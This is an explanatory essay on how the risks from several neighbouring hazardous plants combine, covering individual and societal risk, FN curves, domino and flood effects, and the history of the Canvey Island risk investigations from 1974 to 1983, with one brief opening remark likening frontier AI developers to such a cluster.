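# Cumulative risk from clustered hazardous installations: Canvey Island, Rijnmond and the comparison with frontier AI developers

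## Measuring risk from one plant and from several

Cumulative risk is the total risk to the same people from all the hazardous sources around them. Industrial sources include refineries, chemical works, fuel terminals and gas stores, which tend to be built close together where there is deep water or a pipeline. Safety law mostly deals with these sources one at a time, and a permit usually covers one establishment, meaning everything on one site under one operator. An establishment can contain several installations, such as a tank farm and a process unit. Several establishments whose accidents could harm the same people form a cluster. The risks from the companies that build the most capable AI systems would add up in the same way if a failure at any of them could harm the same public.

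Suppose a house has three plants nearby, each run by a different operator. Each plant exposes a person living there to a 0.4 in a million chance of death a year. The authority limits each plant to 1 in a million, a limit that Dutch law has set for homes, according to the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, a survey of European practice. All three plants comply, but together they expose the resident to a risk of 1.2 in a million, a fifth more than the limit for one plant. No operator's permit records this combined risk.

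### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly chance that an accident at the source or sources considered will kill a person at a given place. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and industrial safety, explained the calculation to the public in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). The analyst estimates how often each important part of the plant fails, including through human error, and how much toxic gas, flammable liquid or radioactivity each failure would release. The analyst then traces each release, in different weather, to a hypothetical person at a particular spot, indoors or out, and adds up the chances of harm from all the significant causes of failure. This is called a quantitative risk assessment. It routinely adds the risks from the pumps, valves and tanks within one plant, but usually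 leaves out the risks from neighbouring plants.

The risk to one person at one spot doesn't show how many people an accident could kill at once. HSE gave the example of a supermarket on land where a permanent resident would run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper runs a very small risk because they spend little time there, but the shop is full of people, so a major accident would be a disaster. Societal risk is the yearly chance of accidents that kill many people at once, stated for each size of accident.

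Analysts usually draw societal risk as an FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, which O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment for Land Use*, defined as the cumulative frequency of events with N or more casualties. HSE has used the point at N = 50 and F = 1 in 5,000 a year as a yardstick. A plant whose curve runs through that point has, each year, a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident that kills fifty people or more, or about 1 in 100 over fifty years of operation. An accident that kills 300 people counts at N = 50 as well as at N = 300, so the curve can only fall or run level from left to right.

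To build the curve, the analyst needs a list of possible accidents, each with a frequency and a number of deaths. *Societal Risk Assessment* (2011), a paper on stores of military explosives, divides time into periods within which nothing relevant changes, since both the explosives and the people nearby come and go, and then considers each possible explosion in each period. With this list, the analyst keeps a running total of the frequencies, starting with the deadliest accident.

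Another measure is the expected number of deaths a year, which is the sum of each accident's frequency multiplied by its deaths. O'Donnell rated this figure as easy to understand but less informative than the curve. Few residents would regard one death every year as the same thing as a thousand deaths once in a thousand years, although the two have the same expected value.

### How the risks add

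Suppose that a resident lives near n independent sources, and that source i has a yearly chance p_i of killing them. They survive the year only if they survive every source, and with independent sources the chances of survival multiply. The total risk is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Multiplying out the brackets gives the plain sum of the risks, minus the product of every pair, plus much smaller terms. For the three plants the sum is 1.2 in a million. Subtracting the products of the pairs, which total 0.48 in a million million, gives the exact answer of 1.19999952 in a million. The plain sum is therefore off by about one part in 2.5 million, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of how often a tank fails. It becomes inaccurate only when the risks are large. Three sources that each carried a 40 percent chance of death would sum to 120 percent, which is impossible,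 while the formula gives 78.4 percent. The plain sum always overstates the risk, so a regulator who uses it errs towards caution.

The individual risk at any location is the sum of the risks that each plant poses there. The most exposed spot near one plant is rarely the most exposed spot near the next, so adding the highest figure from each safety study overstates everyone's risk. Analysts have to overlay the risk maps and add the values at each point.

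FN curves add at each value of N. In the invented example below, the figures are accidents per million years.

| Accidents that kill at least | Plant A | Plant B | Both plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | 300 | 400 | 700 |
| 50 people | 120 | 110 | 230 |
| 200 people | 20 | 10 | 30 |

Frequencies are rates, so as long as the accidents are separate events, their frequencies can be added without correcting for years in which both occur. The yardstick is 1 in 5,000 a year, or 200 per million. At fifty deaths, each plant's frequency is well below the yardstick, but their combined frequency is above it.

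In practice, the risk figures for neighbouring plants may not be comparable enough to add. The consultancy Risktec's *Quantitative assessment of multi facility risks* (2018) warns that neighbouring facilities often have studies built on different rules and assumptions, which the parties must align before anyone combines them. A study's purpose also affects its result. O'Donnell observed that an operator looking for its own weak points may aim for a best estimate from site data, while a regulator advising on new housing generally uses industry-wide data and leans towards caution. Studies can also measure different harms. For housing advice, HSE calculated the chance of a "dangerous dose", enough to kill susceptible people and severely distress or injure most others, and that chance is higher than the chance of death. Some countries, using a method the Danish EPA describes, draw a circle around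 the worst credible accident instead of calculating frequencies. Two overlapping circles show that a house is exposed to accidents at both plants, but they provide no frequencies to add.

### Domino effects and shared causes

Adding the risks of separate plants assumes that each plant's accidents would be the same without its neighbours. This assumption fails when there is a domino effect, in which an accident at one installation causes an accident at another. For example, if a tank at plant A catches fire once in 10,000 years, and each fire has a 1 in 10 chance of bursting a gas sphere at plant B, then fires at A burst the sphere once in 100,000 years. If B's own study estimates that internal faults burst the sphere once in a million years, the total frequency is eleven times that estimate. The accident appears in neither plant's study if A's analyst stops at the fire and B's considers only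 faults inside B.

Article 9 of the Seveso III Directive, the main EU law on major industrial accidents, requires authorities to identify establishments whose closeness may raise the risk or the consequences of a major accident. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti (2025), in *Criteria for the identification and management of domino effects*, proposed a way for Italian authorities to do this. The authority overlays each site's damage zones on its neighbours, and assumes a distance of 1,000 metres where it lacks information. Operators in the resulting group exchange data, locate vulnerable targets such as tanks of liquefied gas, and estimate how likely a given fire or blast is to damage them. Their final list includes both single and domino accidents, with a frequency and consequences for each. Methods for this kind of analysis existed before anyone had tried them at full scale on an existing industrial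 area. Antonioni and Spadoni, in *Quantitative Assessment of Domino Effect in an Extended Industrial Area*, set out to measure how much domino accidents add to the total risk of a real cluster at Ravenna in Italy.

A shared cause, such as a flood or an earthquake, can lead to accidents at both plants on the same day without either plant damaging the other, even if the analyst had treated those accidents as independent. Suppose that each of two plants could have an accident that kills thirty people once in 10,000 years, and that the victims would be different people. If the causes are unrelated, the pair has a thirty-death accident about once in 5,000 years and practically never loses sixty people at once. If the same flood always causes both accidents, sixty people die together once in 10,000 years. The expected number of deaths and the risk to each resident are the same in both cases. Only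 the FN curve differs, extending to sixty deaths when the cause is shared.

For a single resident, adding up the risks from each plant remains fairly accurate even when a shared cause such as a flood can affect several plants, provided that every plant's study included the flood and that two releases together do no harm beyond what each would do alone. Someone who checked only individual risk could therefore miss the problem of a shared cause entirely.

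Floods also make simultaneous failures far more common than multiplying the tanks' individual failure rates suggests. If a flood comes once in 500 years and ruptures any given tank with probability 0.2, each tank fails about once in 2,500 years. An analyst who treated two tanks as independent would expect both to fail in the same year about once in 6 million years. Multiplying the flood's frequency by 0.2 twice gives the correct figure, once in 12,500 years.

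Antonioni, Landucci and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative assessment of risk due to NaTech scenarios caused by floods*, applied this approach to one industrial site. ("NaTech" means a natural event that triggers a technological accident.) They first assessed ordinary internal failures, then four kinds of flood, and treated tank failures as independent of one another only given a particular flood. Including the floods raised individual risk by up to three orders of magnitude. Only the deepest flood reached the chlorine tanks and changed societal risk, adding steps to the FN curve beyond 4,000 deaths, where chlorine tanks fail together. Those death tolls rest on the pessimistic assumption that the population stays in place during the flood. The researchers considered this realistic for a flash flood or a burst levee, but much less so for a long river with days of warning. Because the study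 covered a single facility, it does not measure the risk from a cluster, but a flood can also reach neighbouring sites, and the calculation would be the same for tanks with different owners.

A natural disaster can disable protection too. Marrazzo and Ricchiuti note that plants may lose electricity, cooling and process control while emergency crews are busy rescuing residents elsewhere. Their domino criteria do not yet cover natural hazards. A shared cause of failure can also be non-physical. Engineers sometimes install back-up components designed by separate teams, hoping that the designs will not share a flaw. HSE cited experiments in which software designers working independently on the same problem tended to make similar mistakes. Separate ownership is weak evidence of independence if the designers all learned from the same textbooks.

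### What people tolerate, and what operators must do about it

Whether 1.2 in a million is too much depends on a judgement about who should bear what risk. HSE wrote its 1988 document after Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE distinguished between tolerable and acceptable risk, terms that people often use interchangeably. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of certain benefits, trusting that somebody controls it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. An acceptable risk is one that people will take "pretty well as it is".

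This gives three bands. Above an upper level, the regulator refuses to allow the activity in ordinary circumstances. Below a lower level, in the "broadly acceptable" region, the regulator need not ask for further improvement as long as the operator actually achieves the low risk. Between the two levels, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In law this means paying for a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, so an operator cannot refuse merely because the cost somewhat exceeds the benefit. The courts had never put a number on "gross", and HSE did not want one. But the closer a risk is to the upper level, the more an operator must spend, in proportion, to reduce it.

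HSE set the upper level of risk for members of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year and suggested 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The upper level applies to "any single large scale hazardous plant". If ten plants each exposed the same house to that level of risk, its occupants would face a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, which HSE treated as the most that any substantial group of workers should run.

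The same problem arises less visibly at the lower end of the scale. Each of the three plants in the opening example falls in the broadly acceptable region, where a regulator need not press for further reductions. Their combined risk falls in the ALARP region, where somebody should be looking for improvements, but nobody has to if each operator measures only its own risk. Higher up the scale, each operator would have a weaker duty to spend on safety than the resident's total risk would justify.

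HSE recognised this difficulty with nuclear reactors. Any reactor in a national programme could cause an accident, it wrote, so what matters is "the greater risk attaching to the whole family of plants". Its 1988 text had proposed a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole programme. The 1992 revision applied a limit to each plant instead, because nobody knew the risks of future designs and decisions would be made one at a time, perhaps on proposals from competing utilities. Any judgement about whether the total risk was tolerable would have to rest on "a very broad estimate". The same reasons apply to almost any cluster in which plants are approved one at a time.

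### Flixborough, 1974

British politicians had taken up the subject after an explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, Lincolnshire, on Saturday 1 June 1974. A temporary pipe that staff had installed to bypass a cracked reactor failed, and a cloud of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used in making nylon, escaped and ignited. The blast killed 28 workers and injured 36 more on the site, and HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* lists 53 reported injuries outside it. There would have been more casualties on a weekday, when the main office block would have been occupied. Chemistry World's *Remembering Flixborough* (2024) reports that 200 houses were destroyed and another 1,000 damaged.

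The National Archives' *Flixborough, 1 June 1974* (2014) describes the "huge public debate" about industrial plants and the much stricter rules that followed the disaster. *Third-Party Risk Policies in the Netherlands* (Ale, 2023), a review of Dutch policy, found that major accidents and the public's reaction to them have driven nearly all regulation of hazardous industry. Flixborough was a single plant with one operator, whereas on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, several plants stood near the same homes.

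## The first Canvey Island investigation, 1974 to 1979

About 33,000 people lived on Canvey Island in 1978. The island also had a terminal where British Gas landed and stored liquefied natural gas (LNG), and two tank farms, one belonging to Texaco and the other to London and Coastal Oil Wharves. Upwind, on the Thurrock shore, were several oil refineries, a fertiliser works and a factory that bottled liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a mix of propane and butane. The two roads off the island met at the same roundabout. Sir Bernard Braine, the area's Conservative MP, put the residents' case to the House of Commons on 3 August 1978, and the government replied (Hansard, 1978).

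### Two refineries and an inquiry

Occidental and United Refineries each had planning permission to build an oil refinery on the west side of the island. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard textbook, Occidental began work in 1972 and stopped a year later to review its design, while United Refineries had not started. Beyond the Point's *Proposed United Refineries, Canvey*, a local history page, identifies United Refineries as a consortium of the Italian company ENI and the British-based Murco, and traces its plans to a 1965 permission.

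Braine told the Commons in May 1975 that the existing operators took safety seriously and that the county council inspected them regularly (Hansard, 1975). His complaint was that each installation became more dangerous by standing next to the others, and next to a sea wall whose failure would also cause a flood. By his figures, Canvey's tanks already held up to 121 million gallons of flammable and toxic material, and the two refineries would raise this to 365 million. The pipeline from the methane terminal ran along the top of the sea wall and then beside the main national oil pipeline, past the Occidental site. Braine could find no evidence that anyone had considered the pipelines together when the government approved the Occidental refinery. He later blamed "piecemeal planning decisions" for the island's position.

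On the night of 23 July 1974, Canvey Island's MP, Bernard Braine, delayed Commons business with what he called the longest backbench speech for over a century. Anthony Crosland, the Environment Secretary, then ordered an exploratory inquiry into whether to revoke United Refineries' permission.

The inquiry sat in February and March 1975, as Braine said. Guy Barnett, the junior environment minister who answered Braine in August 1978, dated it to the same months of 1974, which would put it before the speech that prompted it. In December 1974 the Energy Secretary told Braine, in an answer in Hansard, that the inquiry was still to come. In May 1975 Braine spoke of it as having taken place that February, and in Hansard (1976) a minister refers in February 1976 to an inquiry "last year". Barnett's superior, Peter Shore, also dated it to 1975 in Hansard, one day before Barnett spoke.

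The inspector recommended revoking the permission. One of the technical assessors who sat with the inspector suggested a study of "the totality of risks" in the area and of how installations might interact in a fire or explosion. This meant adding up the risks from different operators and looking for domino effects between them, which safety studies of single sites usually left out. The Environment Secretary put off the decision on the refinery and, with the Employment Secretary, asked the Health and Safety Commission, the body above HSE, to arrange the study. Braine welcomed the investigation but thought it gave the government an excuse to do nothing about the refinery in the meantime.

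A few years earlier, no inspectorate could easily have done the job. Harold Walker, a junior employment minister, explained in the 1975 debate that the old Factories Act applied only to factories and protected only their workers, so inspectors might have authority over only a small part of a huge storage site. The main control on the rest was petroleum licensing under a 1928 Act, which left out many dangerous substances. Some hazardous stores in Thurrock needed no such licence, according to a written answer in Hansard, although a gas cloud from Thurrock could drift over Canvey. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 allowed HSE's inspectors to consider a whole site and its effect on the neighbours, but the power Walker described still covered only one site at a time.

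### How the team built up the total

Work began in April 1976, and HSE expected to finish by the end of that year. The work took until April 1978, and Braine put its cost at £400,000. HSE published the report on 20 June. In a statement in Hansard, the Employment Secretary, Albert Booth, called the investigation the first such inquiry in Britain "and probably in the world". The Safety and Reliability Directorate of the UK Atomic Energy Authority did most of the analysis and wrote the technical half of the report. HSE wrote the other half, which summarised the findings, explained how much confidence to place in the figures and made recommendations.

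According to Hansard, the team had instructions to assess the overall risks from "any possible major interactions" among the area's existing and planned plants. The study therefore excluded everyday air pollution, a frequent cause of complaint on the island.

The area ran nine miles from Stanford-le-Hope in the west to Canvey in the east, and was two and a half miles across at its widest. Besides the three sites on the island, it included Mobil's and Calor Gas's plants at Coryton, Shell's at Shellhaven and Fisons' at Stanford-le-Hope. The largest stores were of LNG. Twelve tanks could hold about 106,000 tonnes, 80,000 of it in four in-ground tanks. Another 34 tanks could hold about 29,000 tonnes of LPG, and two more up to 15,900 tonnes of ammonia.

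The report found that none of the companies "had made a systematic attempt to examine and document" the few serious events that might harm people outside their sites. The investigators had no set of seven safety studies to add together, so they visited each plant to find out what went on there, what could go wrong and what the consequences would be. They also examined the movement of dangerous substances by road, rail, pipeline and water, which no single operator's study would have covered in full. Braine counted 56,000 movements of hazardous material a year on Canvey's roads, and expected the refineries to add another 65,000.

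The investigation's coverage was uneven. HSE acknowledged in an answer in Hansard that the team ran out of time to study the design of ammonia ships as closely as that of LNG ships. Hansard also records that there were no detailed statistics for road tankers carrying pressurised gases, and that the Atomic Energy Authority's specialists had only a pilot study of tanker accidents in progress.

Dunster, writing as HSE's deputy director general, said in *The Approach of a Regulatory Authority to the Concept of Risk* that the main dangers were large releases of ammonia, hydrofluoric acid, LNG, LPG and flammable liquids. Ammonia and hydrogen fluoride are poisonous and drift with the wind. Spilled liquefied gas boils off into a cloud that may travel some distance before it ignites. Burning oil can flow out of a broken tank farm and reach nearby houses.

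The interactions between sites or activities were more specific. For example, a fragment from an explosion in a process unit might pierce the ammonia sphere at Fisons, or a train might crash beside the sphere. Splinters from a bursting tank might also puncture other tanks and start a chain of accidents.

For each activity, the team identified accidents that could cause multiple casualties, then estimated how likely each accident was and how many people it would harm. It also selected districts in which to assess the risk, five of them on Canvey. The published totals for individual and societal risk combine the risks from all the operators' plants.

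According to Barnett, HSE told the team to err on the side of pessimism. Patrick Mayhew, a later employment minister, explained in a debate that HSE's knowledge of what a large release of methane might do was far from complete (Hansard, 1980). Dunster, however, wrote that the team made its estimates as realistic as possible. He thought some pessimism was almost certain to creep in, but doubted that it exceeded a factor of ten in either the probabilities or the numbers of casualties.

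A factor of ten is a large error, but adding up the plants' risks does not increase it. If every estimate is at most ten times too high, so is the total. Comparisons between plants are less reliable. If the team exaggerated the danger of LNG more than the danger of refinery fires, for instance, it also overstated British Gas's share of the total.

### The figures before and after improvements

Dunster reproduced what he called typical figures from the report. In the table below they are chances per million per year.

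| Risk | Plants included | Before improvements | After improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of an individual living nearby | Existing | 530 | 130 |
| Death of an individual living nearby | Existing and proposed | 920 | 140 |
| An accident that kills more than 1,500 people | Existing | 1,700 | 300 |
| An accident that kills more than 1,500 people | Existing and proposed | 2,910 | 400 |

The initial individual risk of 530 in a million is about 1 in 1,900 a year. If all 33,000 islanders had run that risk, major accidents would have killed an average of about 17 of them a year, though the deaths would have come in occasional disasters separated by long quiet periods. An accident that killed more than 1,500 people would have happened about once in 590 years, a chance of about 8 percent over fifty years. Even allowing for some overestimation, HSE concluded that the situation had to improve.

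The proposed improvements would cut the individual risk from existing plants by three quarters and the risk of a very large accident by more than four fifths. The remaining individual risk would still be above the 100 in a million that HSE later set as the upper level for a single large plant, although it was the combined risk from at least seven operators. *Lee's Loss Prevention* reports that the second Canvey study, in 1981, estimated rather lower risks.

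As first designed, the new refineries and extensions would have raised individual risk from 530 to 920 in a million. With the improvements, they would raise it only from 130 to 140. Most of the difference came from changes that a company can make cheaply while a plant is still being designed. Barnett singled out a new pipeline for transferring LPG and a water spray at Occidental's proposed alkylation unit, the part of a refinery where hydrogen fluoride may be used. HSE concluded that, on these conditions, it had no health and safety objection to the new plants.

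The figures for large accidents support this conclusion less well. Even after every improvement, the new plants would raise the yearly chance of an accident that killed more than 1,500 people from 300 to 400 in a million. That is an increase of a third, though the published figures look rounded and the true increase might have been rather smaller or larger. The extra 100 in a million is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a disaster far larger than Flixborough. Someone who looked only at individual risk would have seen an increase of 8 percent and might reasonably have called it insignificant.

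### What each operator had to do

HSE turned its findings into engineering work. The main demands, as Barnett and the written answers describe them, were as follows.

| Operator | Demand |
|---|---|
| British Gas | Empty the terminal's LPG pipeline and take it out of service; raise the banks around the in-ground LNG tanks; study ways to limit the harm from a release by ships at the jetty; consider changes to the storage of LNG and LPG |
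| Texaco; London and Coastal Oil Wharves | Increase the capacity of the containment walls around their tank farms |
| Fisons | Analyse the chance that a fragment from an explosion would pierce the ammonia sphere, and the chance of a rail accident near it |
| Fisons; Shell | Analyse how they operated their ammonia plants and would shut off a leak; assess their emergency plans |
| Occidental; United Refineries | Build to HSE's requirements, with safe arrangements for transferring LPG and, at Occidental, a water spray |

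HSE also called for action from bodies that ran no plant. It urged the Port of London Authority to enforce the eight-knot speed limit on all vessels in the estuary, because a collision could release a ship's cargo close to the shore.

HSE concluded that it could require all these improvements under the general duties of the 1974 Act. As Dunster explained, the Act obliges employers to remove risks to their workers and to other people "so far as is reasonably practicable", the standard behind ALARP. A firm could either carry out the work or show that another method would be equally safe. HSE set no time limit at first. In July 1978 it was still in talks with the firms and was preparing a timetable, according to Hansard, and in August Braine asked for an assurance that the improvements would be made without delay.

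HSE relied mostly on persuasion. Between June 1978 and October 1981 it served three enforcement notices, all on one installation, and started one prosecution (Hansard, 1981). The notices went to British Gas in April 1980. A former electrical engineer at the terminal had reported faults in the systems that guarded against overfilling the above-ground LNG tanks, and inspectors found that the high-level alarm was not working on five of the six tanks. Nobody could tell how long the alarms had been out of order. By then, Mayhew said, the firms had completed or begun most of the improvements in the 1978 report. An estimate of risk after improvements depends on operators keeping all their safety equipment, old and new, in working order.

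British Gas attracted the most attention because it accounted for about a third of the total risk from the existing installations. HSE expected that share to stay about the same after the improvements. If the same share applies to the individual risk in the table, the improvements would have cut the terminal's contribution from about 177 to about 43 in a million and the other operators' combined contribution from about 353 to about 87, a fall of about three quarters in each case.

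The similar percentage cuts seem to have been a by-product of decisions about particular walls, pipes and tanks, and there is no sign that HSE aimed for them. The ministers' answers list physical measures and further studies for each firm, but no maximum contribution to the total. Dunster wrote that HSE had proposed no quantitative criteria for accepting risk and dealt with situations mostly case by case. In Hansard (1979), Braine reports that when people living near a planned gas terminal at Braefoot Bay in Scotland asked HSE what level of risk it would accept, it gave them much the same answer.

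No firm appears to have received a numerical share of the permitted risk, because there was no limit on the total to divide. British Gas's third of the risk showed where the danger came from and helped HSE decide where to press hardest, but it did not set how much risk British Gas was entitled to impose. Nor did a firm's legal duty grow because its neighbours were dangerous. Each operator had to do what was reasonably practicable at its own site, and residents bore the combined risk that remained.

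Responsibility for that remainder was also divided. Braine asked the Prime Minister, James Callaghan, which department would coordinate the safety work, the planning applications, the concentration of storage and the emergency plans. Callaghan named no single department in his reply, recorded in Hansard. HSE, which had calculated the total risk, would secure the improvements at existing plants. The local authorities or the Environment Secretary would decide planning applications and could ask HSE for advice. Essex County Council was responsible in the first place for emergency plans and any new road.

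Braine also asked for an annual safety audit of the whole area, with the results going to Parliament. John Grant, a junior employment minister, answered in Hansard that HSE would continue to review the action taken on its report, give the installations priority for inspection and keep the local MPs informed. This committed HSE to checking on the improvements, but not to recalculating the total risk each year.

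The government was meanwhile drafting rules that would make operators of the most hazardous sites produce their own hazard surveys. In this area the rules would have applied to British Gas, Mobil, Calor Gas, Shell and Fisons. They would not have covered the tank farms of Texaco and of London and Coastal Oil Wharves, although HSE wanted stronger walls around both.

### Braine's objections and the government's replies

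On 26 June 1978 Braine chaired a public meeting on Canvey at which the team that wrote the report faced about a thousand residents. By his account, the team completely failed to convince the audience that more refineries would add little to the risk. Three weeks later Castle Point District Council declared its opposition to any refinery on the island. Braine accepted much of what the report said about the existing dangers and welcomed the recommended improvements, but he attacked how HSE presented the risk and what it concluded about new plants.

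Braine objected to the report's use of an average risk for the whole area. He said it stated that people there were three times more at risk than people elsewhere in the country, but the area was nine miles long, and a family next door to the methane terminal was obviously in more danger than one two miles away. He guessed that the nearer family's risk was probably ten times greater, and asked HSE to assess the nearest homes separately so that nobody could "shelter behind generalised assumptions".

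Barnett replied that the team had assessed specific districts, and that the five on Canvey were all comparatively close to the three installations there. This answers part of the objection, because the team had done more than divide one total by the whole population. But Braine wanted a figure for the most exposed houses, and he said before the debate ended that Barnett had not given one. His guess was at least compatible with the published number. If 530 in a million was an average, and one resident in twenty ran ten times that risk, or about 1 in 190 a year, everyone else would have run a risk of about 280 in a million. A regulator deciding whether anybody's risk was intolerable would need the higher figure.

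Braine called the neglect of evacuation perhaps the most serious flaw in the report. Clearing the island would take several hours, and the rescue services would need the same roads to get in. The report suggested that another road might help, but made no firm recommendation. For most of the disasters it considered, Braine said, the report advised people to stay indoors and shut their windows. He asked who would give that advice if a cloud of methane was already moving towards the houses.

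The minister answered that the team were not experts on roads and traffic. HSE had proposed that the responsible authorities study its assessment, and discussions had begun. Shore gave a similar reply in Hansard and promised to consider the results. These replies described the division of responsibilities fairly, and staying indoors may well be best when a cloud will arrive within minutes. They are weaker on ammonia. Braine understood the report to mean that in certain weather a spill could kill people unless they got away quickly. On that reading, the residents' safety depended partly on an evacuation that nobody had shown to be possible.

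Braine was angriest about the refineries. HSE had told a community in danger that the risk could be cut by half or even three quarters, and then that two new hazards could be added. He called this "a lunatic conclusion" and objected that the improvements at the old plants were being used to make room for new ones.

Barnett stressed that HSE's approval depended on the companies building to its requirements, and the report set out the main ones. The planning authorities would make the decision, and Shore would reopen the inquiry into United Refineries' permission so that opponents could argue that the report was illogical.

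The proper baseline for judging the new plants is the risk from the existing plants after improvements, because HSE believed it could require those improvements in any case. Against that baseline, the new plants would raise individual risk from 130 to 140 in a million, and the figure for the very large accident from 300 to 400. Residents would still be much safer than they were at the existing individual risk of 530 in a million, but they were already entitled to the reduction from 530 to 130, so the refinery companies could claim no credit for it.

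HSE had a good case on the first pair of numbers, even by Braine's standard. Braine had the stronger argument on the second pair, or at least HSE should have explained to the residents why an increase of a third was acceptable. HSE had no limit on total risk against which to test either increase.

With Britain's refineries running at only 67 percent of capacity, Occidental had decided by August 1978 not to proceed. United Refineries still wanted to build. The district council had the strongest reason of any local body to keep another plant out, but revoking the company's permission would bring a claim for compensation. Braine said the council could not possibly pay, and he asked the government to face up to the cost.

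Braine also suspected that HSE had given in to pressure from industry. The published report had no appendix 10. He learned through parliamentary questions that the missing appendix was a British Gas paper on LNG explosions, and that the company's experts thought LNG could not explode in the open air. HSE said it had dropped the paper because, unlike the rest of the report, it was a statement by the occupier of one of the sites under investigation, and that it had done so too late to renumber the appendices. Grant had a copy placed in the Commons library. Leaving the paper out seems defensible, since British Gas accounted for a third of the risk and had an interest in the paper's conclusion, but publishing it with a reply would have served the residents better.

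### The decisions of 1979

In the autumn of 1978 HSE advised Castle Point council to grant no new planning permissions within one kilometre of the methane terminal. This would limit societal risk by keeping down the number of people nearby, without changing the plant. HSE was also in effect admitting that distance from the terminal mattered, as Braine had argued in August. He complained that the advice amounted to a danger warning for 8,000 residents and for families with children at four schools. He and the council argued that if the hazard justified such advice, the government should remove the hazard.

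Grant defended the distance by arguing that the worst effects of a gas cloud explosion would be unlikely to extend beyond a kilometre. Braine replied that a cloud could drift up to eight kilometres before it ignited. The two claims are compatible, because Grant was talking about the reach of the explosion and Braine about where it might happen. Even if Grant was right, a cloud could drift towards a family living two kilometres from the terminal and explode close enough to harm them.

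Two explosions in January 1979 brought the subject back to ministers' attention. The French tanker *Betelgeuse* exploded at an oil terminal in Bantry Bay, Ireland, on 8 January. Nine days later the IRA bombed an oil storage tank on Canvey. The tank happened to be empty. Braine pointed out that the 1978 study had not allowed for sabotage. In February he appealed to Callaghan, who told the ministers concerned to re-examine Canvey and report directly to him.

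When the Commons debated the island again on 27 March, Braine pointed to an apparent double standard. HSE had just advised against three new LPG tanks at Flixborough, with a total capacity of 1,200 tons, because two villages lay within a kilometre. Canvey had ten times as much LPG on one site, at a similar distance from far more people, and HSE had not recommended closing it. Grant replied that the question for an existing plant was whether the firm was doing everything reasonably practicable, whereas a new plant raised a question of siting, on which HSE could only advise. He also rejected fixed separation distances in favour of judging each case individually. Under this approach, an existing operator could keep a store that the authorities might refuse to a new one.

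The LPG at the methane terminal was the hazard that British Gas could reduce most easily. In August 1978 Barnett had described it as largely an emergency reserve, and the company was already thinking of cutting it. In December an HSE official wrongly said on television that the stock had fallen from 12,000 tons to 3,000, and later apologised to Braine. By the March debate British Gas had removed nearly 6,000 tons, and Grant expected about 3,000 tons to remain by the middle of April.

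On 2 April Booth told Parliament that ministers had not finished their re-examination (Hansard, 1979), and he made his statement two days later. The methane terminal stayed open, and in May 1980 it was still importing about 12,000 tonnes of LNG a week. Dunster had written that no risk that is easy to reduce can count as acceptable, and the risk from the LPG reserve was easy to reduce. But LNG was the terminal's main business, and British Gas intended to go on importing it for years.

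## The second Canvey report and the British limits drawn from it, 1981 to today

The argument over Canvey's figures continued after the minister's statement of April 1979. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* records that responses to the 1978 report centred on its methods and the size of the risks it calculated. A separate analysis of the report by the consultancy Cremer & Warner came out in 1980 and is cited in Cohen and Davies's *The Wider Implications of the Canvey Island Study* (1984). HSE commissioned further work and published *Canvey: A Second Report* in 1981.

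The methods were easy to criticise because HSE had admitted how little it knew about large releases of methane. Better calculations could show how high the total was, but they could not settle whether the right figure to publish was an average over nine miles, which Braine had attacked.

### How far the estimates fell, and why

*Lee's Loss Prevention* describes the risks in the second report as "rather lower" and adds that HSE had revised the method. Two figures in the 1992 edition of HSE's document on nuclear risk allow a rough estimate of the fall. In the main text, HSE put the chance of a Canvey accident with more than 1,500 casualties, after the improvements, at about 1 in 5,000 a year, or 200 in a million. The 1978 forecast for the existing plants after improvements was 300 in a million, so the estimate fell by about a third.

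The other figure is in an appendix. A government committee had used the second report to set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 500 people. If that was the risk at Canvey, and an accident three times as deadly is a third as likely, the figure for 1,500 deaths is about 67 in a million a year, less than a quarter of the 1978 forecast.

Much of the difference may come from whether each figure includes injured people. Dunster presented the 1978 numbers as deaths, while HSE later wrote of casualties, which can include the injured. The smaller fall is the fairer comparison if the 1978 figures included injured people, and the larger fall is fairer if they covered only deaths. HSE did not say which of its two reports the casualty figure came from, so even the smaller fall might be partly due to rounding.

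Only part of any fall in the estimated risk would have reflected a real improvement in residents' safety. Suppose the old method gives a risk of 100 units for the original plants and 40 after new walls and pipes are added. If the new method gives half the old figure in both cases, the next report will put the improved plants at 20. The published estimate will have fallen by 80 percent, but the danger will have fallen by 60 percent. To separate the effect of the work from the effect of the new method, an analyst has to apply the same method to the plants before and after the work.

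The 1978 team used the same method to calculate the risk before and after the physical changes it assumed the firms would make. Its figure for accidents with more than 1,500 deaths fell from 1,700 to 300 in a million, and that fall came entirely from the changes, provided that the firms made them. By 1980 they had finished or started most of the work. Any fall below 300 must therefore come from a different method or from changes that went further than the team had assumed in 1978.

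British Gas made at least one such change. HSE had asked the company only to consider how it stored liquefied gas, and it had since cut its LPG stock from 12,000 tons to a planned 3,000. In May 1981 a minister told Braine that HSE was preparing a report on the changes since 1978, according to Hansard (1981). Inspectors had made little use of formal orders in the meantime. Hansard (1981) records only one improvement notice in the area between June 1980 and early March 1981, issued to a timber firm.

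Physical changes seem to explain most of the fall from the original 1978 figures, and the new method seems to explain a good part of any further fall. *Lee's Loss Prevention* mentions the revised method and the lower risks together, without separating the effect of the method from that of the physical changes. The distinction matters because British officials later used the result as a limit for other places.

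### The terminal and the refineries

Braine got a public inquiry into the methane terminal. HSE planned to submit a detailed report on how British Gas operated and managed the site, and promised to send Braine and the district council its report on the changes since 1978. The inquiry took evidence in the winter of 1981–82. The inspector reported in September 1982, and the Department of the Environment responded in May 1983.

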